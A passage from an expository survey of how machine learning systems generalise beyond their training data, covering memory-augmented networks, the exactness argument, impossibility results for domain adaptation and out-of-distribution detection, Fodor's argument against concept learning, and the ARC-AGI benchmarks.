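| Reverse a string | Stack | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | Tape | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Add binary numbers | Tape | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Tape | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
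| Sort symbols | Tape, or counters | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

Adding the right memory often turned near-chance scores into perfect ones. On the reversal task, the network with a stack learned to store each symbol and then remove them in reverse order. Some architectures without suitable memory could fit the training strings perfectly, but more data and longer training did not help them generalise. The hierarchy did not predict every result, however. The LSTM, a recurrent network that can count, sorted almost perfectly, while the transformer failed at one of the tasks that need the least memory.

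Delétang and colleagues suspect that the transformers failed because the codes that mark each symbol's position take unfamiliar values in longer strings. Activity in the first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. If they are right, the cause resembles the untrained embeddings in Cacioli's models, and the scores are not evidence that transformers cannot represent the rules. They also say that weights that solve the tasks may exist but that their training did not find them.

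The models in the main experiments also could not read their earlier output. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can use that text as external memory, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models handle long problems.

### The exactness argument

Rocha and colleagues draw a general conclusion from such failures. They argue that a model generalises outside its training data only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

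1. A fitted approximation matches the true rule only where training data forced it to, and nothing corrects it elsewhere.
2. Each type of network can represent only certain functions exactly. A ReLU network can represent piecewise linear functions, but most rules of interest are not piecewise linear.
3. To be reliably right outside its data, a model must therefore apply an operation that matches the true rule by construction.
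4. In the known cases where networks do this, a person built the matching structure into them.
5. More data and larger networks only improve the approximation, so a system that generalises without such help must find exact structures itself.

They call a model "structurally equivalent" to the true process if its parts and operations correspond to those of the process, and this correspondence preserves the process's relations for every permitted input. For example, a program that multiplies x by itself is structurally equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, but a piecewise linear fit is not, however small its error on the training data.

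The requirement applies only to what the model uses when it answers, so a system may search for its rule by any method, including gradient descent. The output doesn't have to be yes or no. A model that calculates an exact probability from given probabilities meets the requirement, but a network whose fitted score is rounded to "yes" does not.

When a system combines exact and fitted parts, an answer has the limits of any fitted parts that contribute to it. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a function that depends only on the distance from the origin. They built this symmetry into their networks by supplying the distance and discarding the angle. At angles absent from training, the average error was 0.046, no worse than at familiar ones. The symmetry did not help at new distances, where the average error was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for ordinary networks.

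### New people in a family tree

The same argument covers rules about new entities. Some networks represent each known person as a list of numbers and each relation as a list to add to it. Suppose Alice is (1, 0) and "parent of" is (2, 1). Adding "parent of" to Alice gives Bob at (3, 1), and adding it again gives Charlie at (5, 2). The network can then represent "grandparent of" as (4, 2). But it has no trained numbers for a new family of David, Eve and Frank, so adding (4, 2) to David's initial numbers will not give Frank's. The rule "a parent of a parent is a grandparent" would work for them immediately.

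This is close to Marcus's argument about inputs outside the training space. Rocha and colleagues limit it to networks that train a separate list for each entity. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network avoids the problem through its relational bottleneck.

Tensor Logic is a language that can express a logical rule as a calculation on tables of zeros and ones. At its strictest setting, it applies the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent exactly to everyone who has a row in the table. A new person needs a new row, which a table of fixed size cannot provide, so the system needs either a separate memory or a way to write the rule out for a logic program to run. Differentiable inductive logic programming takes the second approach, searching for a rule by gradient descent, then extracting it and discarding the network. After training on the numbers 0 to 6, its program worked on whole numbers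 of any size.

### The 56.3% experiment

In their main experiment, Rocha and colleagues tested whether a model can tell which questions outside its training range it can answer. The function was sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter-ring between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the questions concerned points between 2.2 and 4 units away.

Let u = x² + y². In training, u ranged from 1 to 4.84, and in the questions it ranged from 4.84 to 16. The sine function repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so a question with u = 8 has the same answer as a point with u = 1.72, which is within the training range. Questions match the training range in this way when u is between 7.28 and 11.12 or between 13.57 and 16. These intervals make up 56.2% of the question range, and 56.3% of the actual questions fell within them.

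A program that searched through formulas recovered sin(x² + y²) almost perfectly from the training points, so it could identify which questions were answerable from them. Six ordinary networks were wrong on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions, and their answers differed from one another much less than from the correct answers. A detector based on distance from the training data rejected both groups. The answerable questions were further from the data on average than the unanswerable ones, so distance was a misleading way to tell them apart.

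The 56.3% figure depends on the chosen distances. If the furthest questions had been 2.69 units away, it would have been zero. The figure also understates what the program could answer, because the recovered formula gives the right answer to every question. The other 43.7% count as unanswerable only if the program may use the formula's repetition but not the formula itself, although both come from the same inference.

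The comparison also depends on the operations the researchers gave the program, which included the sine function. When they removed sine, the search settled on a wrong formula, and the only sign of the mistake was a larger training error. A network built from sine units fitted the training data much better than a ReLU network, but its errors at new distances were still 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. The program's advantage therefore came from using a single short formula as well as from having sine.

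### Whether exactness is necessary

For many purposes, an approximation is good enough some way beyond the training data. A network that continues x² along the line 8x − 16 has an error of (x − 4)², which is 0.25 at x = 4.5, 1 at x = 5 and 36 at x = 10. Someone who can tolerate an error of 1 can use it up to x = 5. A classifier can tolerate even larger errors, because only the order of its scores matters. Sorscher and colleagues' networks could tell most pairs of new classes apart after a few examples, although nothing suggests that their features exactly matched what defines a class such as coatis.

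Rocha and colleagues reply that their criterion concerns what a model computes, not how well it scores. If so, it is a condition for being exactly right however far the input is from the training data, and most successful generalisation to new categories does not require it.

Their stronger point is that small errors can grow when a system performs many steps. Suppose each of twenty steps adds an error of up to 0.0001. If each step also doubles the error carried over from earlier steps, the total can reach about 105. If each step halves that error instead, the total stays below 0.0002. Exactness therefore matters much more in long calculations that magnify errors than in those that dampen them.

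It is also unclear whether "structurally equivalent" means more than "always right". The square of a whole number n can be computed by multiplying n by itself or by adding the first n odd numbers, so 4² is both 4 × 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7. The two methods use different steps but always give the same answer. If they are not structurally equivalent, a model can generalise perfectly without structural equivalence. If they are equivalent because their answers always match, the criterion is nearly circular, since structural equivalence then just means being right on every input.

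The criterion makes predictions when someone can inspect the network's design in advance. For example, a ReLU network should extrapolate the absolute value of x, which is piecewise linear, but not x², and that is what happens. The training data must also include every corner of the function. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth saw pattern will not reproduce the other forty-seven, even though it could represent them. Nobody can yet list the functions that a large language model represents exactly, so the criterion gives much less guidance for these models. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is not a theorem. They say that a fitted, fully differentiable model would refute it by exactly matching a rule that is not piecewise linear, even on test data chosen to make the model fail.

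### Who supplies the structure, and what counts as the model

People do not always supply the structure, if supplying it means building in each particular rule. Li and Webb's networks developed a mechanism for ABA and ABB patterns from varied data, although their shared embeddings helped somewhat. The formula search also relied on people, who chose its operations. Rocha and colleagues accept that every learner depends on prior assumptions, but argue that a list of operations can at least be inspected. Being able to inspect the operations is a good reason to prefer such systems for some work, but it is not evidence that networks have a unique limit.

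The argument also allows for networks that write programs. If a network is given examples of x² for x between −1 and 4 and writes a program that multiplies x by itself, running the program at 10 gives exactly 100. Rocha and colleagues count this as exact because the network helped to find the rule but does not compute the answer. The limit therefore applies to answers that a network computes directly, and a system can avoid it by running code.

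The network can still select the wrong program, because many programs fit the same examples. It may also misread the input. For example, a program that finds a square's area by squaring the length of its side gives the wrong area if the network estimates that length incorrectly from a photograph.

The argument is weakest for categories such as "chair", which have no known exact rule. People disagree about stools and beanbags, and no formula produced the objects they call chairs. Yet people do generalise to new chairs, so generalisation cannot always require a match with an exact rule. People's naming habits could be treated as the process to match instead, but those habits vary and depend on much besides the object. Rocha and colleagues concede that approximation may suffice for perceptual concepts. They cite tests on ARC puzzles in which direct prediction did better on perceptual concepts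 and written programs did better on precise, multi-step rules. Their argument therefore applies much more to arithmetic, logic and relations than to the animals and household objects in most tests of unseen classes.

### When the data do not determine the answer

Some limits apply to every learner, whatever it can represent. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that receives labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from the target, the data on which it will have to perform. They considered three assumptions:

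- The inputs from the source and the target are similarly distributed, as far as the learner's set of possible rules can distinguish them.
- At least one rule in that set works well on both.
- The same input always has the same label in both, which they call covariate shift.

Earlier research had shown that learning is possible when the training and test inputs are similar and a single rule works well on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

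One of their constructions can be pictured as a street. A learner asks only about odd-numbered houses, is told that each has its recycling collected on Monday, and must predict the day for the even-numbered houses. Any long stretch of the street has about equal numbers of odd and even houses, so the inputs are similar. No house is both odd and even, so no label changes. But the even-numbered houses might all have their collection on Monday or all on Tuesday, and the learner would receive the same data in both cases. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% in one of them.

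The learner lacks information, so a person with the same data would do no better. The labels here are familiar, so the problem can arise even with new members of known categories. A common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with identical training data. This weighting reduces the error to almost zero in one task and raises it to almost 100% in the other.

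A single label from the even side would rule out one of the two cases, but the learner gets none in the theorem's setting. The theorem also covers only the worst case, and it gives no estimate of how often real tasks resemble it. A later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target.

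### Whether a learner can detect new categories

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm trained only on known categories can learn to detect inputs from new ones. They call detection "learnable" if a single algorithm approaches the performance of the best available detector as the training data grow, at a guaranteed rate, for every combination of known and new data under consideration. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives more detail.

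If known and new categories can be combined in any way, detecting the new ones is not learnable for any nontrivial set of detectors. The difficulty arises when known and new categories can produce the same picture. Suppose 10% of the pictures of known animals and 50% of the pictures of new ones are brown blurs. Whether it is best to label a blur as known or new then depends on how common new animals are.

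| Share of new animals in use | Blurs of known animals, out of all pictures | Blurs of new animals, out of all pictures | Best answer for a blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 0.5% | Known |
| 50% | 5% | 25% | New |

The training data contain no new animals, so they cannot show which row applies.

Detection can be unlearnable even when known and new pictures never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of detectors that meet three conditions. The set cannot sort arbitrarily large collections of inputs in every possible way. For any input, some detector in the set flags it as new. There is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector in the set can accept as known. A learner trained on a sample of known pictures cannot determine whether the gaps between them contain more known pictures or new ones.

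Standard ReLU networks of a fixed size have limited flexibility in this sense. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that some architecture makes detection learnable in the case without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but this helps little in practice because there are so many possible pictures. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, the number of possible colour pictures has about 7,400 digits.

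The results are more encouraging when new inputs always stay at least some minimum distance from known ones. A method that measures the distance to the nearest training examples then works, under certain conditions on the inputs and the known categories. Photographs of objects and handwritten digits are roughly this far apart. When known and new categories look alike, this guarantee no longer applies, and Fang and colleagues leave open the question of when detection is feasible. Li and colleagues' network, which was trained on cats and could barely detect dogs, faced this harder problem.

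The negative results depend partly on how strict the definition of learnability is. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, which roughly requires one amount of data to be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount depend on the case. Several of the impossibility results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases.

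Fang and colleagues note that detectors perform much better when trained on some examples from outside the known categories, a method called outlier exposure. Their theorems exclude such examples because an engineer often cannot know in advance what the new categories will look like.

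## Philosophical arguments about whether machines can form new concepts

The proofs about straight-line extrapolation and undetectable new categories apply only to one type of network or to learners that lack some information. Showing that no machine could form a new concept would take a more general argument, based on what learning is. The best-known such argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who was writing about people.

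In this debate, a concept is a mental representation that lets someone think about a property, such as being a dog. The corresponding category is the set of dogs.

### Fodor's argument

Suppose a psychologist shows someone shapes of various sizes and colours and says which ones are "daxes", until the person works out that a dax is anything small or red. Psychologists call this concept learning. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, explain why Fodor disagreed in *The Language of Thought* (1975). On his account, the person uses the examples to choose between hypotheses, such as "daxes are the small things" or "daxes are the things that are small or red". The examples change how strongly the person believes each hypothesis, but the person must already be able to think it. The person therefore learns only which concept goes with the word "dax".

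"Small or red" at least combines simpler concepts. Fodor was more concerned with primitive concepts, which have no simpler concepts as parts. If "red" is primitive, the only correct hypothesis about it is that it applies to red things, and nobody can consider that hypothesis without already having the concept. The argument has four steps:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against examples.
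2. Forming the right hypothesis about a primitive concept requires that same concept.
3. So nobody can learn a primitive concept.
4. All other concepts are combinations of primitive ones, so learning cannot extend the range of things a mind is able to think.

Fodor also used the argument against the psychologist Jean Piaget in a debate held in 1975 and published in 1980. According to *Fodor and the innateness of all (Basic) concepts*, Piaget held that children form hypotheses from what they encounter and revise the ones that fail. Fodor objected that this does not explain where the concepts in the hypotheses come from.

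His conclusions became broader over time.

| Text | What nobody can learn | Where it comes from instead |
|---|---|---|
| *The Language of Thought* (1975) | Primitive concepts | They are innate |
| An essay of 1981 | Nearly every concept with a one-word name, because attempts to define such words almost always fail | They are innate, and experience triggers them |
| *LOT 2* (2008) | Any concept, primitive or complex | A brain process that is not learning |

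The 1981 version of the argument implies that people are born with the concept of a carburettor, and even of fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which people vault canals on a pole. Fodor admitted in the essay that he was not convinced himself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated such things, but Rule and Piantadosi point out that this objection does not identify which step is faulty.

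By 2008, Fodor's argument against concept learning no longer depended on the claim that most concepts are primitive. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, quote his example of learning the concept "green or triangular". The learner, he argued, has to test the hypothesis that the concept applies to things that are green or triangular, but anyone who can think of things that way already has the concept. Fodor concluded that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused".

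### Why the argument covers networks too

Rule and Piantadosi note that the argument applies equally to neural networks. A network's architecture determines which settings of its weights are possible, and each setting amounts to a hypothesis about how to label inputs. Training selects one of these settings but does not add any. For example, no amount of training gives a ReLU network a setting that computes x² exactly for every number. Alan Turing raised much the same puzzle about learning machines in 1950. The rules of such a machine must specify from the start how it will react to anything that happens to it, so it is hard to see how the machine could really change. Turing did not think this ruled out learning machines.

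The comparison with networks also shows a weakness in the argument. For an untrained image classifier, some setting of the weights would make it recognise zebras. If the existence of that setting were enough for having the concept, every untrained network of the same design would have it, along with the concepts of coatis and numbats. In any useful sense, a network gains the ability to recognise zebras when training finds the right weights.

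Sourabh Niyogi made a similar point in the abstracts of a symposium on Fodor's puzzle (Niyogi, Snedeker and colleagues, 2005). If we say that a child already has every concept in any theory it might ever adopt, then it never acquires a new one. If we say that it has only the concepts in its present theory, then it acquires new ones whenever that theory changes. Niyogi considers the choice between the two arbitrary.

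In the symposium transcript, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), Fodor replied that theories consist of concepts as sentences consist of words, so a new theory cannot explain where its concepts came from. This is a fair objection to any account that takes theories for granted, but it does not apply to the image classifier, whose weights change without anyone stating a theory.

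### Learning without testing hypotheses

Margolis and Laurence deny that learning a concept has to involve testing hypotheses. A person forms the concept of a black swan just by seeing one for the first time. A student can pick up the concept of a valid argument from a teacher's definition. A mind could also have a mechanism that tracks which properties occur together and forms a new concept whenever two of them nearly always do. None of these requires the learner to propose a hypothesis and look for evidence.

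These concepts are all combinations of simpler ones. For primitive concepts, Margolis and Laurence start from Fodor's own theory of what gives a concept its meaning. Roughly, a mental symbol means "zebra" if zebras reliably activate it, and if other things, such as a horse in poor light, activate it only because zebras do. To acquire the concept, a person therefore needs a symbol with the right connection to zebras.

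They describe how a person could acquire a symbol for zebras through experience. The person encounters zebras, records their stripes, shape and way of moving, and links these to a new symbol. The person also assumes that animals of one kind share some hidden nature, and so stops applying the symbol to a striped animal that turns out to be a painted horse. Zebras then activate the symbol, but it does not mean "striped horse-like animal", and the person may never have considered what makes something a zebra.

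Fodor replied that this explains how someone gets a concept but does not show that they learned it. If studying hydrodynamics happened to give people the concept of a dog, they would have learned hydrodynamics but not the concept. Similarly, some ancient Greeks thought stars were holes in the heavens, and this false theory still allowed them to think about stars. For Fodor, people learn something from an experience only if the experience is evidence for it.

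Margolis and Laurence answer that such cases are flukes, while the zebra case is not, because the same process would have produced the concept of a giraffe if the person had met giraffes. Fodor claimed that learning a concept is impossible, so he would have to rule out every case. A few odd cases cannot do that, just as penguins do not show that birds can't fly. During the symposium, Laurence offered to give up the word "learning" if Fodor accepted that these concepts are neither innate nor the result of something like a blow to the head.

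Given that offer, much of the disagreement becomes one about whether to call a machine's new concept "learned". The machine lacked a usable concept before and gained one by a process that depended on the right experience, which is what matters for recognising unseen categories.

The zebra account still relies on a good deal of innate structure, including the ability to detect stripes and the expectation that animals have hidden natures. At the symposium, the psychologist Alison Gopnik recalled a machine learning collaborator telling her that anyone who limits what a learner can conclude is already a nativist, and can only argue about the degree. In that sense, every learner with an inductive bias has something innate. But as Gopnik replied, this is a much weaker claim than Fodor's, which is that the concepts themselves are innate.

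### Hypotheses the learner has not yet put together

Fodor's conclusion may not follow even if people do learn concepts by testing hypotheses. Margolis and Laurence imagine a dancer learning Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance of eight moves. She watches her classmates, gets some moves wrong, watches again and corrects them. Eventually she knows only one move is missing. When she sees it, she becomes certain of the whole dance, and she puts the full sequence together in her mind only after that. She had all the evidence before she had the concept, so she did not need the concept to evaluate it.

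A dancer learning a sequence by watching might put it together first and then watch again to check it. She would then have the concept before she finished testing it, as in the situation Fodor had in mind. Margolis and Laurence reply that learning takes time and can include both acquiring a concept and later confirming it. Fodor's conclusion that concepts cannot be learned follows only if learning must end as soon as the learner has the concept.

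*Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (Deigan, 2023) offers another reply to Fodor's argument. Many models of human learning generate hypotheses by random sampling. Just as a beginner can hit the bullseye once by luck without having the ability to hit it, a learner can come up with the right hypothesis by chance without having had the ability to think it beforehand. Rule and Piantadosi point out that this reply works only when chance plays a real part, so it would not cover a learner that works through hypotheses in a fixed order.

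These replies address the charge of circularity but not Fodor's claim about the range of possible thoughts. The dancer still combines moves she already knows, and a random sampler can produce only the hypotheses its design allows.

### Whether learning can extend what a mind can express

The psychologist Susan Carey has argued that children do extend this range when they learn to count, through a process she calls bootstrapping. As Rule and Piantadosi describe her account, children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of words with little meaning. They then match the first few words to small sets of objects, which they can already represent. By extending this match along the list, they form concepts of larger numbers, which Carey says go beyond their innate representations.

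The philosopher Georges Rey replied that children must have been able to represent numbers all along, since otherwise they could not have made the extension. In Rey's terms, bootstrapping increases the expressive power a child can actually use, but not the range of meanings the child's mental symbols could in principle express. Rule and Piantadosi add that Carey does not specify which analogies a child can consider. If a fixed set of basic operations generates all of these analogies, the child could in principle have formed the new number concepts from the start.

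Rule and Piantadosi accept this but argue that it is not a serious problem. Some very simple systems, including machines with fewer than two dozen rules, are Turing-universal, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too, partly because people can learn to use such systems and reason about them. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express every possible concept by combining its primitive operations, so learning cannot expand the range of concepts it can express, and new concepts do not require new primitives.

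Actual minds have limited memory, however, so learning can extend what they are able to express. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time, and some concept requires six. The mind cannot express the concept directly, but it can combine three of the symbols and name the result, do the same with the other three, and then combine the two names. If each name can stand for five symbols, five names cover 25 of the original symbols, and another round of naming brings this to 125. Psychologists call this chunking, and Rule and Piantadosi cite computer models that learn this way.

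Fodor accepted in 1975 that people gain something practical from this, for example when they learn a natural language, but he considered such gains theoretically uninteresting because his argument was about minds with unlimited resources. Rule and Piantadosi respond that people have limited resources and do gain, although a mind with unlimited resources and a universal basis would not. Fodor's conclusion matters only for a mind with unlimited memory but a restricted set of operations, and they see no reason to think people have such minds.

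Being able to express a concept is also different from having found it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, so picking out one program of that length takes 100 bits of information if there is no reason to favour any of them. Some of that information can come from examples or teaching, and some from a bias towards certain programs. Calling the result "only a recombination" is accurate but gives little indication of how hard it was to find. It also applies to almost any human invention if people build their concepts from a fixed basis too.

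Whether a machine's basis is restricted or universal depends on its design. A ReLU network of fixed size has a restricted basis, so Fodor is right that learning cannot extend its range. A system that can write and run programs has a universal basis, apart from limits on time and memory.

### How layered networks could form abstractions

Fodor's opponents still have to explain how a learner gets from particular examples to a general concept. Empiricist philosophers, who hold that knowledge comes mainly from experience, tried this long before computers. In 1690 John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this as an idea with contradictory parts. Berkeley and David Hume proposed instead that people think of a particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. But then the mind has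 to choose suitable examples, which Hume attributed to a "magical faculty" that nobody could explain.

Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, argues that deep convolutional networks show how both could work. Pictures of chairs differ in the chair's position, size and angle, none of which affects whether it is a chair. Buckner calls this nuisance variation. A network can reduce the effects of this variation over many layers by alternating two operations.

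The first is convolution, whose filters respond to features such as vertical edges. The second, max-pooling, takes a filter's responses at several neighbouring positions and passes on only the largest. The table gives an example with four positions.

| Picture | Filter's responses at the four positions | Passed on to the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| An edge on the left | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.9 |
| The same edge, further right | 0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 |
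| No edge | 0, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 |

The next layer receives the same value wherever the edge is, so it can detect corners without a separate detector for every position. Later layers do the same for corners and shapes. By the last layer, a chair seen from the front and a chair seen from behind can have more similar features than a chair and a table seen from the same angle. On this account, Locke's general triangle is a region in the space of features that contains triangles of every shape and excludes squares, rather than a picture of a triangle.

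Networks can also run in reverse to generate pictures of new chairs from chosen angles, which bears on Hume's problem. They can do this because the deeper layers of a trained network still contain information about position and angle, often in a form that is easier to read out than from the original picture. The network therefore mostly separates irrelevant variation from what matters, rather than discarding it.

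Buckner's main example is chairs because the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 1991 that no vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary pictures. By 2018 several convolutional networks could label chairs in cluttered photographs with 50% to 70% accuracy. Chairs were the hardest of the 20 classes in that test. Buckner also cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Without searching through future moves, its networks still won 85% of their games against Pachi, a program that simulated more than 100,000 games per turn. Patterns on a Go board keep their value when the board is rotated or reflected, so Buckner argues that this kind of abstraction is not limited to vision.

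The chair networks had learned from pictures labelled "chair", so people had supplied the category. *Throwing light on black boxes* (López-Rubio, 2020) discusses networks trained without object labels. Researchers trained them to recognise scenes, such as dining rooms and parks, and found that individual units had come to respond to chairs, tables or trees. In related networks that generate scenes, switching on a unit could add an object to the picture, along with suitable surroundings, but this often failed where the object did not belong, such as a door in the sky.

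López-Rubio concludes that the object categories that networks form when trained to classify scenes, such as chairs, are naturally present in the pictures and do not depend on human knowledge. The first claim is plausible because nobody told the networks that chairs exist, but the second goes too far. People supplied the scene labels, and rooms with a human purpose, such as dining rooms, contain chairs for human reasons. Researchers also matched the networks' units to human categories after training. The experiments show that a network can form a category that nobody named for it, as a step towards a different task.

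Fodor objected to treating such units as concepts. He insisted at the symposium that concepts have to combine, so that anyone who can think "brown" and "cow" can think "brown cow", and he argued that statistical clusters do not. Whether a network's features combine is partly an empirical question. The additive features that Uselis and colleagues found do combine, though large pretrained models had them only in part. Many networks therefore have the weakness Fodor described, but not all networks must have it.

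### Categories whose members look nothing alike

Most chairs have a seat and a back, however much they differ otherwise, whereas three chairs, three horses and three knocks at the door share only their number. For the concept of number, the objects' appearance and the order in which they are counted are both nuisance variation. Ten objects can be counted in more than 3.6 million orders, all giving the same answer. Buckner leaves open whether a convolutional network could discover number or logical validity without help, and suggests that it might need additional components, for instance to state explicitly which rearrangements to check.

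Small convolutional networks had trouble with sameness, which supports this caution. Layers that remove irrelevant variation were not enough by themselves. Buckner's combination of filters and pooling may not be necessary either, since transformers now do much of the same work without it.

An older and much simpler network formed groups whose members shared no features. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland presented it at the 2005 symposium, and Niyogi and Snedeker's transcript describes how it worked. The network learned facts about 32 items in four families of eight. No two families had any inputs or outputs in common, so items from different families shared no properties. But the pattern of similarities among items was the same in every family, as if each had its own version of a robin, a canary, an oak and a pine.

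All the items passed through the same hidden units. After training, the network represented items with corresponding roles similarly, so one family's "canary" was close to another's, although it drew finer distinctions less accurately. Rogers argued that this grouping did not reduce to the features the network had started with, and that the network could use it to generalise, for example if the corresponding items all turned out to have the same name.

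The result is good evidence that a network can group things by their role instead of their appearance. However, every item had been in the training data, so the result does not show that the network could identify the role of an item from an entirely new family. Rogers also acknowledged that the outcome depended on the architecture, the initial features and the starting weights. When Laurence asked whether such groupings could correspond to something like an object's function, Rogers said nobody had yet made that link.

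### What a limit on machines would require

Fodor's argument cannot establish a limit on machines alone. Its premises apply to any learner that tests hypotheses, so if it is sound, people cannot learn concepts either. Yet people have the concept of a carburettor, so they must have been born with it or acquired it in some way other than learning. An engineer could in principle build innate concepts into a machine, but it remains an open question whether a machine could also acquire concepts in that other way.

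In 2008 Fodor suggested that a person acquires a concept by first learning what typical examples are like, and that the brain then turns this stereotype into a concept by a process that is not psychological, "a kind of thing that our sort of brain tissue just does". He gave no reason to think that only brain tissue could do this and that machines therefore could not. He compared the process to a system settling into an attractor, a stable state that it moves towards from nearby states, and artificial networks can have attractors too.

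A successful argument would need a premise that is true of every possible machine and false of people. One candidate is that people form concepts by a process that no computer could carry out. Rule and Piantadosi assume instead that the mind is a computation, and Fodor's argument does not depend on denying this. Anyone who denies it has to identify the process and show that it cannot be computed, which neither Fodor nor the critics discussed here attempt to do.

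People can also easily mistake the limits of a particular method for limits of learning, as happened with small convolutional networks and sameness. In *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, published in the same volume as Fodor's exchange with Piaget, Papert argued that Noam Chomsky considered some grammatical structures unlearnable because Chomsky's model of learning was too simple. Papert expected AI research to reveal more powerful ways of learning, and innate structures that psychologists had never suspected, from which other abilities could grow.

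## Tests in which every task has a new rule

Shang and colleagues trained networks on 35 rules, then tested them on five similar rules that had been withheld. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed a stricter test, in which every task has its own rule and the system's developers don't know the rules in advance.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. The same can't be inferred of a chess program, because its developers may have supplied the strategy or trained it on millions of games. Chollet argues that developers can make a system reach almost any level of skill by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge it starts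 with), its experience and how hard it is to generalise from them. By this definition, if two systems start with similar priors and get similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

The developers' knowledge matters too. In the 1960s, a programmer named Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests, but Evans had already worked out how to solve such problems. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which handles situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which handles situations new to its developers as well. Lampert and colleagues' system, for example, had never trained on the withheld animals, but its designers had a list of attributes that covered them.

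Chollet also ranks generalisation by how far it reaches. Local generalisation covers new examples of a known task, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, such as all household chores. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet considered people, and possibly other intelligent species, the only examples of extreme generalisation.

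### A puzzle in the ARC format

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI. Each task gives example pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. A task has at least two pairs, typically three, and the grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The test-taker receives a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the right output.

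The table describes a made-up puzzle of this kind. Every input grid is black apart from a few coloured shapes.

| | Shapes in the input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| First example | One red shape of 6 cells, two blue shapes of 2 cells and 1 cell | A row of three red cells |
| Second example | One green shape of 5 cells, one red shape of 3 cells | A row of two green cells |
| Test | One blue shape of 7 cells, one yellow of 4, one red of 2, one green of 1 | ? |

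Most people would probably answer with four blue cells, one for each shape, in the colour of the largest. But the row could instead have half as many cells as the largest shape, rounded down. This rule also fits both examples, giving three cells for the red shape and two for the green one, but on the test grid it gives three blue cells. The test-taker needs an inductive bias to choose between the two rules, just as a learner does when horns and manes both separate cows from horses.

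ARC's designers state the bias they expect. They build the rules only from what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions that people share from early childhood. Chollet lists four kinds:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
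- Things have distances, directions, and an inside and an outside.

Someone who did not assume that the grid contains objects would see only coloured cells, with no shapes to count. The puzzles avoid language and school knowledge, so that people gain no advantage from either. Chollet wrote that systems with fewer priors than the test assumes are at a disadvantage, and that systems with more should not be compared on it. Large language models have learned from much of the web, so they arguably fall into the second group.

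### Three versions and their scores

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles harder, often by combining several rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports a human score of 100%, meaning that at least one person solved each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, puts the average person's accuracy at 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

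ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a few possible actions, but no instructions or stated goal, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score on each level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the system needed, then squaring the result, up to a limit. If the person needed 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action.

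The table gives scores on puzzles and games that ARC Prize has not published.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the first competition | About 20% |
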